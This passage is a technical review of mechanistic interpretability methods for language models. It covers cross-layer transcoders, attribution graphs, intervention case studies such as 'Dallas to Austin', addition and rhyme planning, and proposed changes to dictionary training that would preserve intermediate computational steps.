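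Šekrst and Geld's argument is therefore convincing for the claim that a feature's direction affects the output. It is less convincing for claims about the steps in between, because a wrong explanation can still predict the right effects. The CLT for the Boolean network, for example, predicts the right effect for its active feature but has the wrong number of steps. Editing a fact has the opposite strength and weakness, because the change doesn't depend on the dictionary but the researcher's interpretation of the result does. A fully independent test would intervene on an intermediate step found without the dictionary and measure the effect on the original model's output. The CLT fails such a test when $e$ is erased in the Boolean network.

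## Case studies that interventions support or put in doubt

To check a particular explanation, researchers pick one behaviour, read a mechanism off the attribution graph and test it on the original model, because an average over many prompts can't show whether that explanation is right. The published examples are a favourable sample. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports that attribution graphs gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts tried on Claude 3.5 Haiku, and its case studies were chosen from these successes.

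### Two routes to "basketball"

The 18-layer research model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball" at 65% confidence. In Ameisen and colleagues' CLT graph, two routes lead to this answer. One starts at the words "plays" and "sport" and raises the scores of sports in general, including football. The other starts at Jordan's name and runs through features related to basketball, which raise the score for "basketball" and lower the score for "football".

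The researchers used constrained patching to suppress each group of features in the original model. Suppressing either the "sport" group or the "Michael Jordan" group had a large effect on the answer but a much smaller effect on the other group. Suppressing the basketball features in the middle of the second route also had a large effect.

These results show that each group affects the output. They also support the claim that the routes are separate, because if one group drove the other, suppressing it would have weakened both. It is less clear how much of Jordan's effect passes through the basketball features, because the graph also has a direct edge from the Jordan features to the answer. To compare the two paths, a researcher would have to suppress the Jordan features while holding the basketball features at their usual values.

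Some of the researchers' choices may have biased the results in the graph's favour. They grouped features by hand, and the "Michael Jordan" group included features with other meanings, such as one that is more active on the word "synergy". They also chose the range of patched layers that gave the largest effect. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues fixed the labels and groups before measuring any effects, so they could not regroup features to fit the results.

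### Adding 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=" with "95". In the CLT graph, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for adding the two, which activates features for sums ending in 5. Other features represent the rough size of the numbers and give a sum near 92, which combines with the last digit to give 95.

To test this, Ameisen and colleagues suppressed each group of features by multiplying its activity by −1. The results fit the graph. Suppressing the last-digit features of either number weakened the rest of the last-digit route and left the size route mostly intact, while suppressing the size features did the reverse.

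The model's answers fit less well. With the features for the 6 suppressed, it confidently answered 98. The tens digit did not change, and the 8 could come from adding 9 to itself. By the same reasoning, suppressing the 9 should give 92, because 6 + 6 = 12, but the model answered 91. The explanation for 98 came after the result and failed on the only other case it applied to, and Ameisen and colleagues themselves warn against reading much into it. The interventions still show that the last-digit features affect the last digit of the answer.

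A citation in an academic text provided a better test of the intermediate step. Lindsey and colleagues found the same 6-plus-9 feature active where the model was about to give the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with one for adding 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998, as the proposed mechanism implies. Suppression showed that the feature had only a weak direct effect on the output and acted mostly through later features for the sum. Because changing an intermediate value produced the matching answer, the result supports the claim that the model computes the year in steps.

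It is less certain that the model looks up pairs of digits in a stored table, as the graph suggests. A single feature can't detect every pair of numbers that adds up to 5. Before the threshold, its input is one contribution from each number plus a constant, so

$$h(1,4) + h(2,3) = h(1,3) + h(2,4)$$

where $h(a,b)$ is the input when the numbers are $a$ and $b$. If the feature is active for both pairs on the left, it must also be active for at least one pair on the right, and neither of those adds up to 5. A CLT therefore needs a step between copying the digits and representing their sum. The model's own neurons have the same constraint, but they may deal with it differently.

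In their 2025 review, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues cite evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them with trigonometric operations. Transcoders are trained to preserve information but not geometry, so a graph can show a table of separate cases even when the model uses one continuous structure. The change from 1995 to 1998 doesn't show which of these the model uses, because the inserted direction could correspond to a table entry or to a position on the helix.

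### Replacing Texas with California

Lindsey and colleagues also examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku arrives at "Austin" when a prompt asks for the capital of the state that Dallas is in. The CLT graph shows two routes. In one, the model first works out the state, as features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for naming a capital to promote "Austin". The other is a memorised shortcut from Dallas to the answer.

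Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but barely affected the features for naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for naming a capital made the model give answers that weren't capitals.

The researchers then replaced the intermediate concept, Texas, with California. They collected the California features by running the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas. When they suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". Šekrst and Geld use this case as their example of a test with some independence from the transcoder.

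This is good evidence for a claim about steps, because the prompt still mentioned Dallas and a model relying only on the shortcut would have kept answering "Austin". Together, the experiments show that Dallas affects Texas and that Texas affects the answer. They don't show how much the shortcut contributes, which a researcher could measure by suppressing the Dallas features while holding the Texas features fixed.

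Cross-layer features make the swap a little harder to interpret, because inserting a California feature may also insert part of what later MLPs would have computed from California. Patching only a short range of layers would reduce this problem. But the two-step route does not depend on cross-layer features. According to the 2025 review, graphs for the much smaller Gemma 2 2B show both the Texas step and the shortcut, and the first of these replications used per-layer transcoders.

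An intervention can also work when the graph lacks the relevant step. Claude 3.5 Haiku gives the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the features for antonyms with features for synonyms taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in the language of each prompt. They had to insert the synonym features at about four times their normal strength before the answer changed. So these features affect the output, but the graph doesn't explain how, because the antonym features seem to act partly by changing where the model attends.

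### Random features as a control

Strong interventions can disrupt a model no matter which features they change. To show that the labels on a group of features matter, researchers need to compare the effect of changing that group with the effect of changing other features in the same way.

Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, ran such a comparison on Gemma 2 2B with a public CLT. Their method automatically groups features by when each is active on a few short prompts about the relevant concepts. For the Dallas prompt, it placed 458 of 1,182 features into eight groups. They then suppressed the groups for one state and amplified those for another, to see whether the model would name the second state's capital. For every swap, they built control sets by randomly choosing the same number of features in each layer from outside the labelled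 groups. They let attention change in response to the interventions, so the test was less favourable to the graph than one with frozen attention.

When Dallas was the target and the other 49 states were the starting points, the automatic groups produced "Austin" in 40 cases and the human-labelled groups in 38. Random features never produced it. Features chosen for their high influence in the graph produced it in only 6 cases, even when about 100 were used and their total influence exceeded that of the human-labelled groups.

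Across all 2,450 ordered pairs of states, the labelled groups succeeded 72.8% of the time and random features 0.7%. On the other topics, the labelled groups succeeded on 77.8% of pairs when the question was who wrote the book a character appears in, 41.7% for the founders of companies and 18.9% for the first names of painters. Random features succeeded on at most 7.6% of pairs in any of the four topics.

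In three of the four topics, random features suppressed the original answer more than the labelled ones did. A drop in the original answer is therefore weak evidence for an explanation. Producing the new answer the explanation predicts is much stronger evidence, and random features rarely did this.

The comparison still gave the labelled groups some advantages. Birardi and Paulo tried seven combinations of the city, state and capital features for each pair, whereas the random control had three sets of features. They searched for a strength that worked in the same way for both. More importantly, some of the combinations included features for the target capital. If a researcher inserts features for "Austin" and the model says "Austin", this doesn't test whether the model would have reached that answer through Texas. The results support the claim that these features control the answer, but Birardi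 and Paulo do not claim to have identified the full mechanism.

*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) compares each SAE feature that responds to a single token with five random features from the same SAE that have similar activity. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating the single-token features lowered the relevant logit more than ablating the random features at the same positions. The difference held even among the least active quarter of features, so high activity alone doesn't explain it.

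*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) uses a similar control for a group of 26 SAE features associated with a model correcting itself after researchers steer it off topic. Ablating the group made self-correction less common. Ablating three random groups, matched for how often and how strongly their features were active, had no such effect on the same prompts. The paper doesn't describe the 26 features as a circuit for detecting off-topic text. Matched controls can show that an effect is specific to certain features, but these two experiments didn't test the steps between the features and the output.

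### Words planned in advance

To write a rhyming line that makes sense, a model may have to choose the last word early. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". In the graph, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

Suppressing the "rabbit" features at that point changed the words before the end of the line to suit "habit". The same intervention had no effect at other tokens. The researchers also inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended its line with the inserted word 70% of the time. These experiments show that the features affect both the final word and the words before it. But Lindsey and colleagues found such features in only about half of the poems they investigated,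 either because the model doesn't always plan or because the CLT had no feature for the planned word.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, used per-layer transcoders to look for planning in five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They count a model as planning only if a feature for the planned word causes the model to produce that word later (forward planning) and to produce earlier words that make it fit (backward planning). Being able to predict a later word from the model's activations isn't enough to show planning.

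In one task, models complete the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is". The best answer is "an accountant", so the correct article depends on a noun the model has not yet written. Only the 14-billion-parameter model reliably produced "an" where it was needed, while the two smallest always produced "a". In the 14-billion-parameter model's graphs, features for "accountant" activated features for saying "an".

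Hanna and Ameisen set the planning features to zero on prompts that a model got right, which made "an" less likely. On prompts that it got wrong, they multiplied the features by five, which made "an" much more likely. This also worked in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, which have similar features but use them less reliably. Neither intervention had much effect when the answer was "a", the more common article. Setting random features to zero also occasionally made the answers worse, but amplifying random features didn't improve them.

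Hanna and Ameisen also tested the intermediate step, since the "accountant" features might promote "an" directly, without the features for saying "an". They changed the planning features again while holding the model's other features fixed. The effects were much weaker, and amplifying the planning features now did harm as often as good. This is close to the test of changing A while holding B fixed, and it supports a claim about steps. Because the experiment froze all the other features, it shows that the effect passes through later features in general but doesn't isolate the ones for saying "an".

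The result would be harder to interpret with a CLT, because freezing the other features would leave in place whatever a cross-layer "accountant" feature wrote to later layers.

On poems, the Qwen3 models did less planning than Claude 3.5 Haiku. Hanna and Ameisen steered the models by replacing the rhyme features at the end of the first line with those from another poem. The larger models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time; without steering, they rhymed about 60% of the time. To test for backward planning, Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from the steered and unsteered lines and had the steered model finish both. It was about equally likely to produce the new rhyme, so the words written under steering didn't lead up to that rhyme any better than those written without it. The experiment supports forward planning but gives little evidence of backward planning, except for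 some features in the larger models that seemed to prepare short phrases such as "in the night".

Comparisons between model sizes also depend on the transcoders. A circuit may seem to be missing from a small model because its transcoders are worse. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), a different study of Qwen3 models, checks for this by comparing each replacement model's outputs with the original's. For the smallest model, the most likely next token matched 98.7% of the time. This makes poor transcoders an unlikely explanation for the missing circuit, but the transcoders could still have reproduced the outputs through different steps than the original model uses.

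### Two explanations of a memorised licence

A CLT and per-layer transcoders (PLTs) can lead to different conclusions about whether a model uses general knowledge or a memorised answer. Lange and colleagues found such a case in the text of the MIT licence, a common free-software licence. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", Gemma 2 2B predicts "sell" with nearly 100% probability.

In the PLT graph, two groups of features in late layers produce this answer. One promotes any form of the word, including "sold", "selling" and "sale". The other is active on lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more of them, such as "edit", "build" and "install". The first group gets input from features for the phrase "and/or" and for software licences, and some directly from words specific to this licence. Lange and colleagues conclude that the model uses its general knowledge of grammar even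 here, and that memorisation adds a correction to it.

The CLT graph also has features for outputting forms of "sell" and a feature that is active at every comma in this particular list. But these connect mainly to features in the first two layers, which either identify individual tokens or are active on almost everything. The researchers found no counterpart to the group for present-tense verbs. On this evidence, the model looks up a memorised answer and makes almost no use of general grammar.

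To check whether the verb features were specific to the MIT licence, Lange and colleagues had a language model write 20 prompts containing lists of present-tense verbs and 20 control prompts. The features were active at the expected positions in 11 of the 20 verb prompts and in none of the controls. Steering them with a factor of −0.7 changed the prediction in the licence from "sell" to "selling".

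The researchers then wrote a made-up licence that also had a list of present-tense verbs. The same features were active, and steering them similarly shifted the predictions towards words such as "publishing", "printing" and "licensing". The model can't have memorised this text, so the features must have some use beyond memorised passages.

This is good evidence that the verb features are present in varied contexts and can change the form of the next verb. It is weaker evidence that the model normally uses them to produce "sell" in the MIT licence. The researchers steered features in layers 22 and 25 of a 26-layer model, where a feature can affect the output almost directly. Subtracting a direction that promotes present-tense verbs would make those verbs less likely even if the model had computed "sell" in another way. The experiment had no matched random features, and it didn't test the earlier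 steps in either graph.

One reader objected that the case might show only that this CLT had missed one feature. Lange and colleagues replied that this was their point, since the training loss favours CLTs that miss features in middle layers. They also acknowledge that the CLT could be right and that Gemma may retrieve the licence from something like a lookup table, in which case the intermediate structure would be an artifact of the PLTs.

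To help decide between these explanations, a researcher could test the disputed step by removing the verb information from the residual stream before the late layers, at normal strength, and checking whether the model still predicts "sell". If the PLT graph is right, the model's preference for "sell" over "selling" should weaken. If the CLT graph is right, the preference should change little, as long as the removal leaves the token information intact. Repeating the test on the invented licence would show whether the model depends less on the verb features when it has memorised the text.

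### Counting characters with a weakly causal crosscoder

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied a behaviour whose steps they could test without relying on a dictionary. When a text has lines of a fixed width, Claude 3.5 Haiku uses the preceding lines to predict where to break the next one. It has to track the number of characters in the current line, compare it with the line width and determine whether the next word will fit. Tokens come with no character counts, so the model has to compute them.

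The researchers used a weakly causal crosscoder with 10 million features. Ten features responded to successive ranges of the character count. One was active from about 35 to 55 characters, for example, and another from about 45 to 65. In the attribution graph, these features combined with features for the width of earlier lines to activate features for how much room was left. Those combined with features for the likely next word to predict a line break.

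Gurnee and colleagues then looked for the character count in the model's activations without using the crosscoder's features. They averaged the residual stream at an early layer for each count from 1 to 150. Six dimensions captured 95% of the variation between these averages, which lay along a curve. Removing the dimensions that carried the count greatly worsened the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break. As a control, they removed the same number of random dimensions.

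They also changed the count directly, on a prompt whose last line had 42 characters, by subtracting the average activation for 42 and adding the average for another count. This edit, made within the six dimensions at three early layers and the last two tokens, was enough to change whether the model broke the line. A similar edit to the representation of the room left on the line also changed the prediction.

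The weights of the attention heads suggested how the model compares the two numbers. The researchers trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the character count and the line width from the residual stream. They passed the probes' directions through the query and key matrices of a head identified from the graph. The head matched each count with a slightly larger line width, which makes it attend to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full. A random head in the same layer didn't align the two this way. Several heads aligned them with different offsets, and together they gave a more precise estimate of the remaining room.

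Finally, Gurnee and colleagues used the mechanism to find text that would mislead the model. Some of the heads that track line breaks also attend to "@@", a marker in files that record code changes. Inserting "@@" into ordinary prose without changing the line length drew these heads' attention away from the line break and disrupted the prediction. Most of the 180 two-character sequences tested had only a moderate effect, and the few with the largest effects were mainly symbols used in code. Sequences that drew more attention away from the line break also tended to disrupt the prediction more.

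These experiments support a claim about steps more fully than the CLT case studies do. The researchers changed the count and the remaining room separately, and the weights show how the model gets from the count to the remaining room. They didn't change the count while holding the remaining room fixed, so the count may also act through other routes. *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* adds related evidence from a small transformer trained to predict line breaks. Removing the dimensions for the character count had no effect early in training, but it mattered more as the curve formed.

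The evidence for the crosscoder itself is less direct. None of these tests depended on its decoders, so they don't show whether it described the layers between its features correctly. It mainly helped the researchers work out what to look for. They had first tried probes and patching without the graph and made little progress, partly because they were looking for quantities the model doesn't represent cleanly, such as a mixture of token position and line width.

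## Changes to training and architecture meant to keep intermediate steps

Dictionaries that lose fewer intermediate steps would be useful, because testing every mechanism without a dictionary, as in the line-break study, would take a great deal of work. Researchers have proposed several changes to dictionary training, and some have gone back to the model's own neurons or weights. The changes to cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) have had little testing on language models.

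### Matching how a layer responds

Ordinary training compares a transcoder's output with the MLP's output on each input. Olah suggested also comparing how the two outputs respond to small changes. The Jacobian of a layer is a matrix of these responses, in which the entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which output $i$ changes with input $j$. Jacobian matching adds a penalty to the training loss:

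$$\|J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{TC}}\|_F^2$$

This is the sum of the squared differences between the entries of the two matrices.

At the input $p$ from the absolute-value example, each of the network's first three outputs changes at rate 1 with its corresponding input and at rate 0 with the other two. A datapoint feature with $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$ reconstructs the output on $p$ with zero error, but it makes all three outputs change at rate 1 with all three inputs. Six of these nine rates are wrong by 1, so the penalty is 6.

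Computing the penalty directly is expensive. Gemma 3 4B has a 2,560-dimensional residual stream, so each of its MLPs has more than 6.5 million such rates at every token. Olah instead multiplies both Jacobians by a random vector $v$ and compares the results, which backpropagation makes cheap:

$$\mathbb{E}_v\,\|J_{\text{MLP}}\,v - J_{\text{TC}}\,v\|_2^2$$

The average over many random vectors equals the full penalty up to a constant. In the example, suppose each of the three entries of $v$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The squared difference is 12 for the two vectors whose entries all have the same sign and 4 for the other six, so the average is $(2 \times 12 + 6 \times 4)/8 = 6$.

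Comparing weights would not work as well, because different weights can compute the same function. For example, reordering a network's neurons changes the weights but not the function or its Jacobian. The same is true of doubling a ReLU neuron's input weights and bias while halving its output weights.

In Olah's experiment, the penalty removed the datapoint feature but left the features for the three individual numbers slightly rotated from the ideal ones.

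Training can also satisfy the penalty without fixing the mechanism, by learning features with large weights and very negative biases. For example, $\text{ReLU}(10x - 9.99)$ is only 0.01 at $x = 1$ but has a slope of 10 there. Such a feature can correct the Jacobian while adding almost nothing to a penalty on total activity. According to Olah, a tanh penalty helps considerably because it comes closer to counting active features. Penalizing each feature's contribution to the Jacobian might also help, but Olah only suggested it.

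If the MLP uses superposition, it may not be desirable for a transcoder's Jacobian to match the MLP's perfectly. For example, a feature might be spread over 10 neurons that each also help represent other things. When only that feature is active, Olah expects the MLP's Jacobian to have one strong direction for the feature itself and nine weak ones from the neurons' other roles. A transcoder that matched all ten would be modelling interference along with the feature.

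Olah tested the penalty only on the toy problem, and *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review from July, still describes it as a proposed solution. Measurements on language models do suggest room for improvement. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* reports a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 between the Jacobians of an ordinary transcoder and the MLP it imitates, in layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. A sparse transcoder cannot reach 1, because it has too few active features to cover all the MLP's directions. But in late layers of three Gemma 3 models, keeping only as many of the MLP's own neurons as the transcoder had active features gave similarities 0.1 to 0.2 higher.

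For a CLT, the penalty's effect would depend on which responses it compares. Near the traced input of the Boolean network, the two-step circuit and the one-step substitute both compute $a - b - c + d - 3$, so a penalty comparing their responses to the original inputs would not detect the missing step. Their responses to $e$ at the input to layer 1 do differ, with a rate of 1 in the network and 0 in the substitute.

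Penalising mismatched responses to each layer's own input would therefore expose the shortcut, but it would also discourage every other use of cross-layer decoders. For example, if layers 5 and 6 compute a feature in parallel, layer 6 still responds to its own input, and a feature that reads layer 5 cannot reproduce that response. A narrower penalty could compare only the responses to what the intervening layers added.

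### Removing the discount for writing to many layers

The usual CLT penalty depends on the length of a single vector made by joining a feature's decoder vectors, so writing to extra layers adds little to it. The Boolean network study proposed summing the vectors' lengths across layers instead, as the most promising change to try first, but did not include training a CLT this way.

Lindsey and colleagues summed the lengths in their 2024 crosscoders, before the CLTs that this change is meant to fix. Ameisen and colleagues used the joint length for their 2025 CLTs. Lindsey and colleagues report that the joint length gives a better trade-off between reconstruction error and the number of features active across the whole model, so summing the lengths would probably make the graphs larger or less accurate.

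The traced input of the Boolean network shows how much the change could achieve. The lookup feature writes $e$ and $h$ at layer 0, a vector of length $\sqrt{2}$, and $i$ at layer 1, a vector of length 1. If the feature's value is 1 and there is no tanh, the joint penalty is $\sqrt{3} \approx 1.73$. Using separate features for layers 0 and 1 gives a penalty of $\sqrt{2} + 1 \approx 2.41$, so training favours the single-feature shortcut. With summed lengths, the penalty is 2.41 for both options, which removes the shortcut's advantage, but nothing in the loss favours keeping the intermediate step.

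A tanh can make the penalty for the lookup feature lower than for the two separate features again. If the tanh is applied to the summed length, with a scaling constant of 1, the penalty is $\tanh 2.41 \approx 0.98$ for the lookup feature and $\tanh 1.41 + \tanh 1 \approx 1.65$ for the two separate features. Applying the tanh to each layer's length separately would make the penalties equal again.

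A practitioner who tried summed lengths while training CLTs for Qwen 3, and described the experiment only in an online comment, saw little change in how active features were spread over the layers. The decoder lengths varied more than before, which made the constant inside the tanh harder to set. This suggests that the summed length was inside the tanh, and the returning discount may explain part of the result. The spread of active features is also only an indirect sign of skipped steps. The experiment therefore doesn't settle whether summing the lengths preserves more steps.

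The Boolean network's designers listed two other untested ideas. One is to penalise large differences between layers in the number of active features, but this could add spurious features to a dictionary for a layer that does little. The other is to reward features whose activity follows that of real neurons in each layer.

### Limiting how far a feature can write

The same researchers also propose letting each CLT feature write only to a few nearby layers, such as the next five. Training would then take much less compute. In an 80-layer model, a full CLT has 3,240 blocks of decoder weights, while one whose features each write to five layers has about 400. The limit would also prevent features from skipping over many layers, which the researchers had often seen them do.

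The CLT could still skip steps inside the window. The shortcut in the Boolean network goes from layer 0 to layer 1, so even a window of two layers would allow it. Only a window of one layer, which turns the CLT into a set of per-layer transcoders (PLTs), guarantees that each layer's output comes from features at that layer.

Lindsey and colleagues tried limiting their acausal crosscoders to windows of layers to save compute. Performance improved steadily as the windows widened, so no width was clearly the best trade-off. A windowed crosscoder performed about as well as a smaller one that covered every layer with the same compute.

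That result gives no reason to prefer a window of five layers over three or ten, but it concerns reconstruction and sparsity, not skipped steps. Crosscoder features also read from every layer in their window, whereas a CLT feature reads from one. To choose a window for a CLT, researchers would need to measure how often the model's actual chains of computation fit inside it, for example by cutting connections between layers.

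### Restricting which features connect

Even a correct set of features can give a confusing circuit if each feature depends slightly on thousands of others. One early-stage project trained cross-layer transcoders in which each feature can depend on only a limited number of earlier features. The project used Pythia-70M, a six-layer model, and applied sparse autoencoders to the attention outputs.

The method starts from the fixed weights between features, with $V^{ud}$ for the matrix of weights from an earlier dictionary $u$ to a later one $d$. A mask $M^{ud}$ of ones and zeros keeps some of these weights and deletes the rest. Leaving out some complications for attention, the later features' values are then

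$$\tilde{F}^{d} = \sigma\Big(\sum_{u} \big(M^{ud} \odot V^{ud}\big)\,\tilde{F}^{u}\Big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the dictionary's activation function and $\odot$ multiplies the matrices entry by entry. Training learns the mask along with the features, and the same connections apply to every prompt.

Each training step runs the dictionaries twice, first on the model's real activations (the ordinary run) and then on only what the permitted connections supply (the restricted run). The loss penalises reconstruction error in both runs, differences between the runs, and the number of connections. Training on the restricted run alone could produce a new model that reaches the same activations by different means. Including the ordinary run keeps each dictionary close to the real computation.

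Reconstruction error fell as the number of connections rose, then levelled off because errors built up from layer to layer. In the run with about 100 connections per feature, many features and connections made sense on inspection, including a feature that was active on capitalised words following "of". Many other features never became active, which also happened with ordinary training. The researcher doubted that the results gave more insight than the largest weights in ordinary dictionaries would, and expected clear benefits only below about 20 connections per feature.

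Fewer connections do not necessarily mean fewer skipped steps. In the Boolean network, the lookup table has four features for true expressions, each reading four inputs, for a total of 16 connections. The real two-step circuit needs 12, with two for each of $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$, and four for $i$. A penalty on all connections would therefore favour the real circuit. But the project did not restrict connections from the tokens' starting vectors. If $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ counted as starting values, the lookup table would use no restricted connections and the real circuit would use four, so the penalty would favour the lookup table.

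In *SCALAR*, Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues (2025) measured how concentrated the connections between pairs of SAEs are. They ranked the connections by importance, kept progressively fewer, and recorded how far the model's predictions moved from the original. On a four-layer model with 216,000 parameters, they tested Jacobian SAEs, which are trained to have few strong responses between features on either side of an MLP, rather than to match the MLP's Jacobian. The concentration score improved by 8.5% overall but got worse in the first and last layers.

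The staircase SAE gives each layer all the features of earlier layers plus a new set. Between 55% and 75% of a layer's active features came from earlier sets. Adjusted for the number of possible connections, the score improved by about 60%, and the improvement carried over to GPT-2 small. Without this adjustment, the score was worse across the MLPs of the later layers.

Staircase SAEs are attractive for avoiding skipped steps because a persistent concept can keep one feature throughout the model while each layer's SAE still computes that feature's value from its own layer. Unlike in a CLT, an early feature therefore cannot substitute for a later layer's computation. However, the shared weights give a feature the same direction in every layer, whereas many crosscoder features change direction across layers. As with other SAEs, researchers must still work out what happens between layers.

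### Using the model's own neurons

Researchers turned to dictionaries because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) show that neurons can still give small circuits. They first looked at subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, such as choosing "are" over "is" after "The parents". When they set all but about 200 MLP neurons to their averages, the model kept almost all of its preference for the correct verb. Setting those 200 to their averages instead removed almost all of it.

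Two choices made the circuits this small. First, Arora and colleagues used the values of an MLP's neurons before its final matrix mixes them, whereas earlier comparisons had used the MLP's output. This reduced the size of the circuits about a hundredfold. Second, they calculated each neuron's contribution on a linearised copy of the model, with attention patterns, normalisation and part of each neuron's nonlinearity held fixed, but ran the ablations on the original model.

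Their linearised contributions, like those in attribution graphs of transcoder features, add up correctly but do not necessarily predict the effect of a change. For a neuron that multiplies $x$ by itself, for example, the method uses only half the true slope.

Arora and colleagues also compared two kinds of edge between neurons. One includes everything that passes through MLP neurons in between, and the other includes only the direct effect. In the chain from A through B to C, the first kind would give A an edge of 7 to C alongside B's edge of 6, which counts the route through B twice. Direct edges worked better in the ablation tests, where about a tenth of the candidate edges preserved over 80% of the model's preference.

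They then traced how the instruction-tuned version of the model names the capital of the state containing Dallas. From 257 important neurons, they picked 23 by hand and sorted them into six groups, including one for Texas and one for naming a capital. Suppressing the Texas group made the model name other states' capitals. Changing a single neuron for naming capitals switched the top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 similar questions. Intervening on the group for the concept of a state did not change the top answer. These experiments support the claim that the neurons affect the output, but they did not hold the Texas neurons fixed while changing the Dallas ones, so they don't isolate the Texas step.

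*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* examines how much transcoders improve on neurons. The researchers treated each neuron's positive and negative values as separate features and kept only the few dozen strongest per token. This alone worked badly in Gemma 3 4B. After they trained a linear map to correct the MLP's output, the model's predictions were closer to the original's than with transcoders, although transcoders reconstructed the activations more accurately. The correction is a learned approximation, so the replacement model no longer consists only of the original's parts.

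The researchers also found that many transcoder features copy single neurons. In late layers of many of the 13 public transcoders they examined, these features accounted for about half or more of all feature activity and nearly all of the similarity to the MLP's Jacobian. Without them, the similarity in layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B fell from about 0.3 to 0.05. Features that didn't copy single neurons were less likely to reappear when the researchers retrained a transcoder from a different random start.

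In the two CLTs the researchers studied, features with a larger share of cross-layer weight tended to be less similar to their closest neuron (correlations ranged from −0.59 to −0.93). They take this as a preliminary sign that cross-layer connections are not faithful. The correlation could also arise because a feature that several layers compute jointly would not resemble any single neuron, even if the CLT described it correctly.

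Neurons are also harder to interpret than transcoder features. In a search for features that detect common word pairs such as "social security", the best transcoder feature was most active on the right pair 75.6% of the time, while the best neuron almost never was. When Gemma translated the Russian word for "red", three neurons with mixed meanings were active, including one that responded to both "red" and "transparent". Some transcoder features combined two to four neurons into a cleaner feature for red.

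Some training changes keep transcoder features closer to neurons. Starting each feature's encoder from a neuron's input direction raised the share of features that still resembled a neuron after training from 11% to 92%, with no loss of reconstruction quality. A stricter design, which lets a feature become active only when its assigned neuron is among the strongest, increased the unexplained variance by 0.026. These results come from per-layer transcoders (PLTs). In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), the same changes might tie a feature to a real neuron at the layer it reads, but the feature's decoders could still write the results of later steps.

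A neuron has no such decoders, because it writes only to its own layer's output. A neuron graph therefore can't attribute layer 10's work to layer 1, though pruning the graph can still delete a step. Frozen attention is also still a problem. If several layers compute a feature together, it appears as separate neurons that someone has to group, and grouping can merge a chain of steps as a CLT does.

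Researchers can also build a model whose computation is easier to check. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a transformer designed so that each MLP's output is a sum of a few known vectors. A transcoder's decoder vectors matched these more closely than an SAE's did, with an average cosine similarity 52.6% higher. This supports transcoders as models of a single layer's computation. Researchers could also use such a network to test whether a CLT keeps different layers' computations separate.

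### Splitting up the weights

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, decompose the model's weights instead of its activations. They write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces plus a small remainder:

$$W = \sum_c U_c V_c^{\top} + \Delta$$

Each piece reads one direction, $V_c$, and writes one direction, $U_c$. The pieces and the remainder add up exactly to the original matrix. A second network learns to predict each piece's importance at each token, on a scale from 0 to 1, and training keeps as few pieces important as possible.

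If a piece has an importance of 0, removing all or part of it should leave the model's output unchanged, no matter how much of the other unimportant pieces is also removed. Training tests this with random combinations of removals and with combinations that an optimiser selects to change the output the most.

This requirement is meant to rule out lookup tables. Suppose a decomposition had one piece for each training input, built to give the right output on that input alone. Keeping only the matching piece for each input would reproduce every output, but the decomposition wouldn't describe how the model works. The pieces for other inputs would count as unimportant, yet putting some of them back would ruin the output. The decomposition would therefore fail the test, although it would pass a check that removed all the unimportant pieces together.

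Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The method used about 10,000 pieces, and an average of 205 were important at each token. Allowing more pieces did not increase the number in use, whereas PLTs and CLTs kept dividing their features more finely as their dictionaries grew. Keeping only the important pieces raised the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.94, the loss the original model had reached after about 12% of its training compute.

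The decomposition balanced accuracy and sparsity better than PLTs and CLTs trained in the usual way, but it trains on the model's final output, while transcoders normally train on each layer's activations. This advantage disappeared when all the methods had the same objective, though the decomposition still did better on measures it had not trained on.

The pieces also cover the matrices that determine which tokens attention heads attend to. In the second attention layer, one pair of pieces accounted for several heads' attention to recent tokens, and removing the pair's contribution eliminated that attention in all of them. An attribution graph with frozen attention would not have explained this behaviour, because it takes attention patterns as given.

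Every piece belongs to one matrix in one layer, so it can't stand in for a later layer's computation. Grouping pieces from several layers into larger components weakens that protection, but Bushnaq and colleagues did this only rarely. The decomposition is also not fully robust, because some supposedly unimportant pieces can change the output drastically in combination. A search for the most damaging combination found a divergence from the original model's predictions of 0.83 after 20 steps and 40.2 after 320. The researchers argue that full robustness may be too strict a requirement, but they don't know how much is enough.

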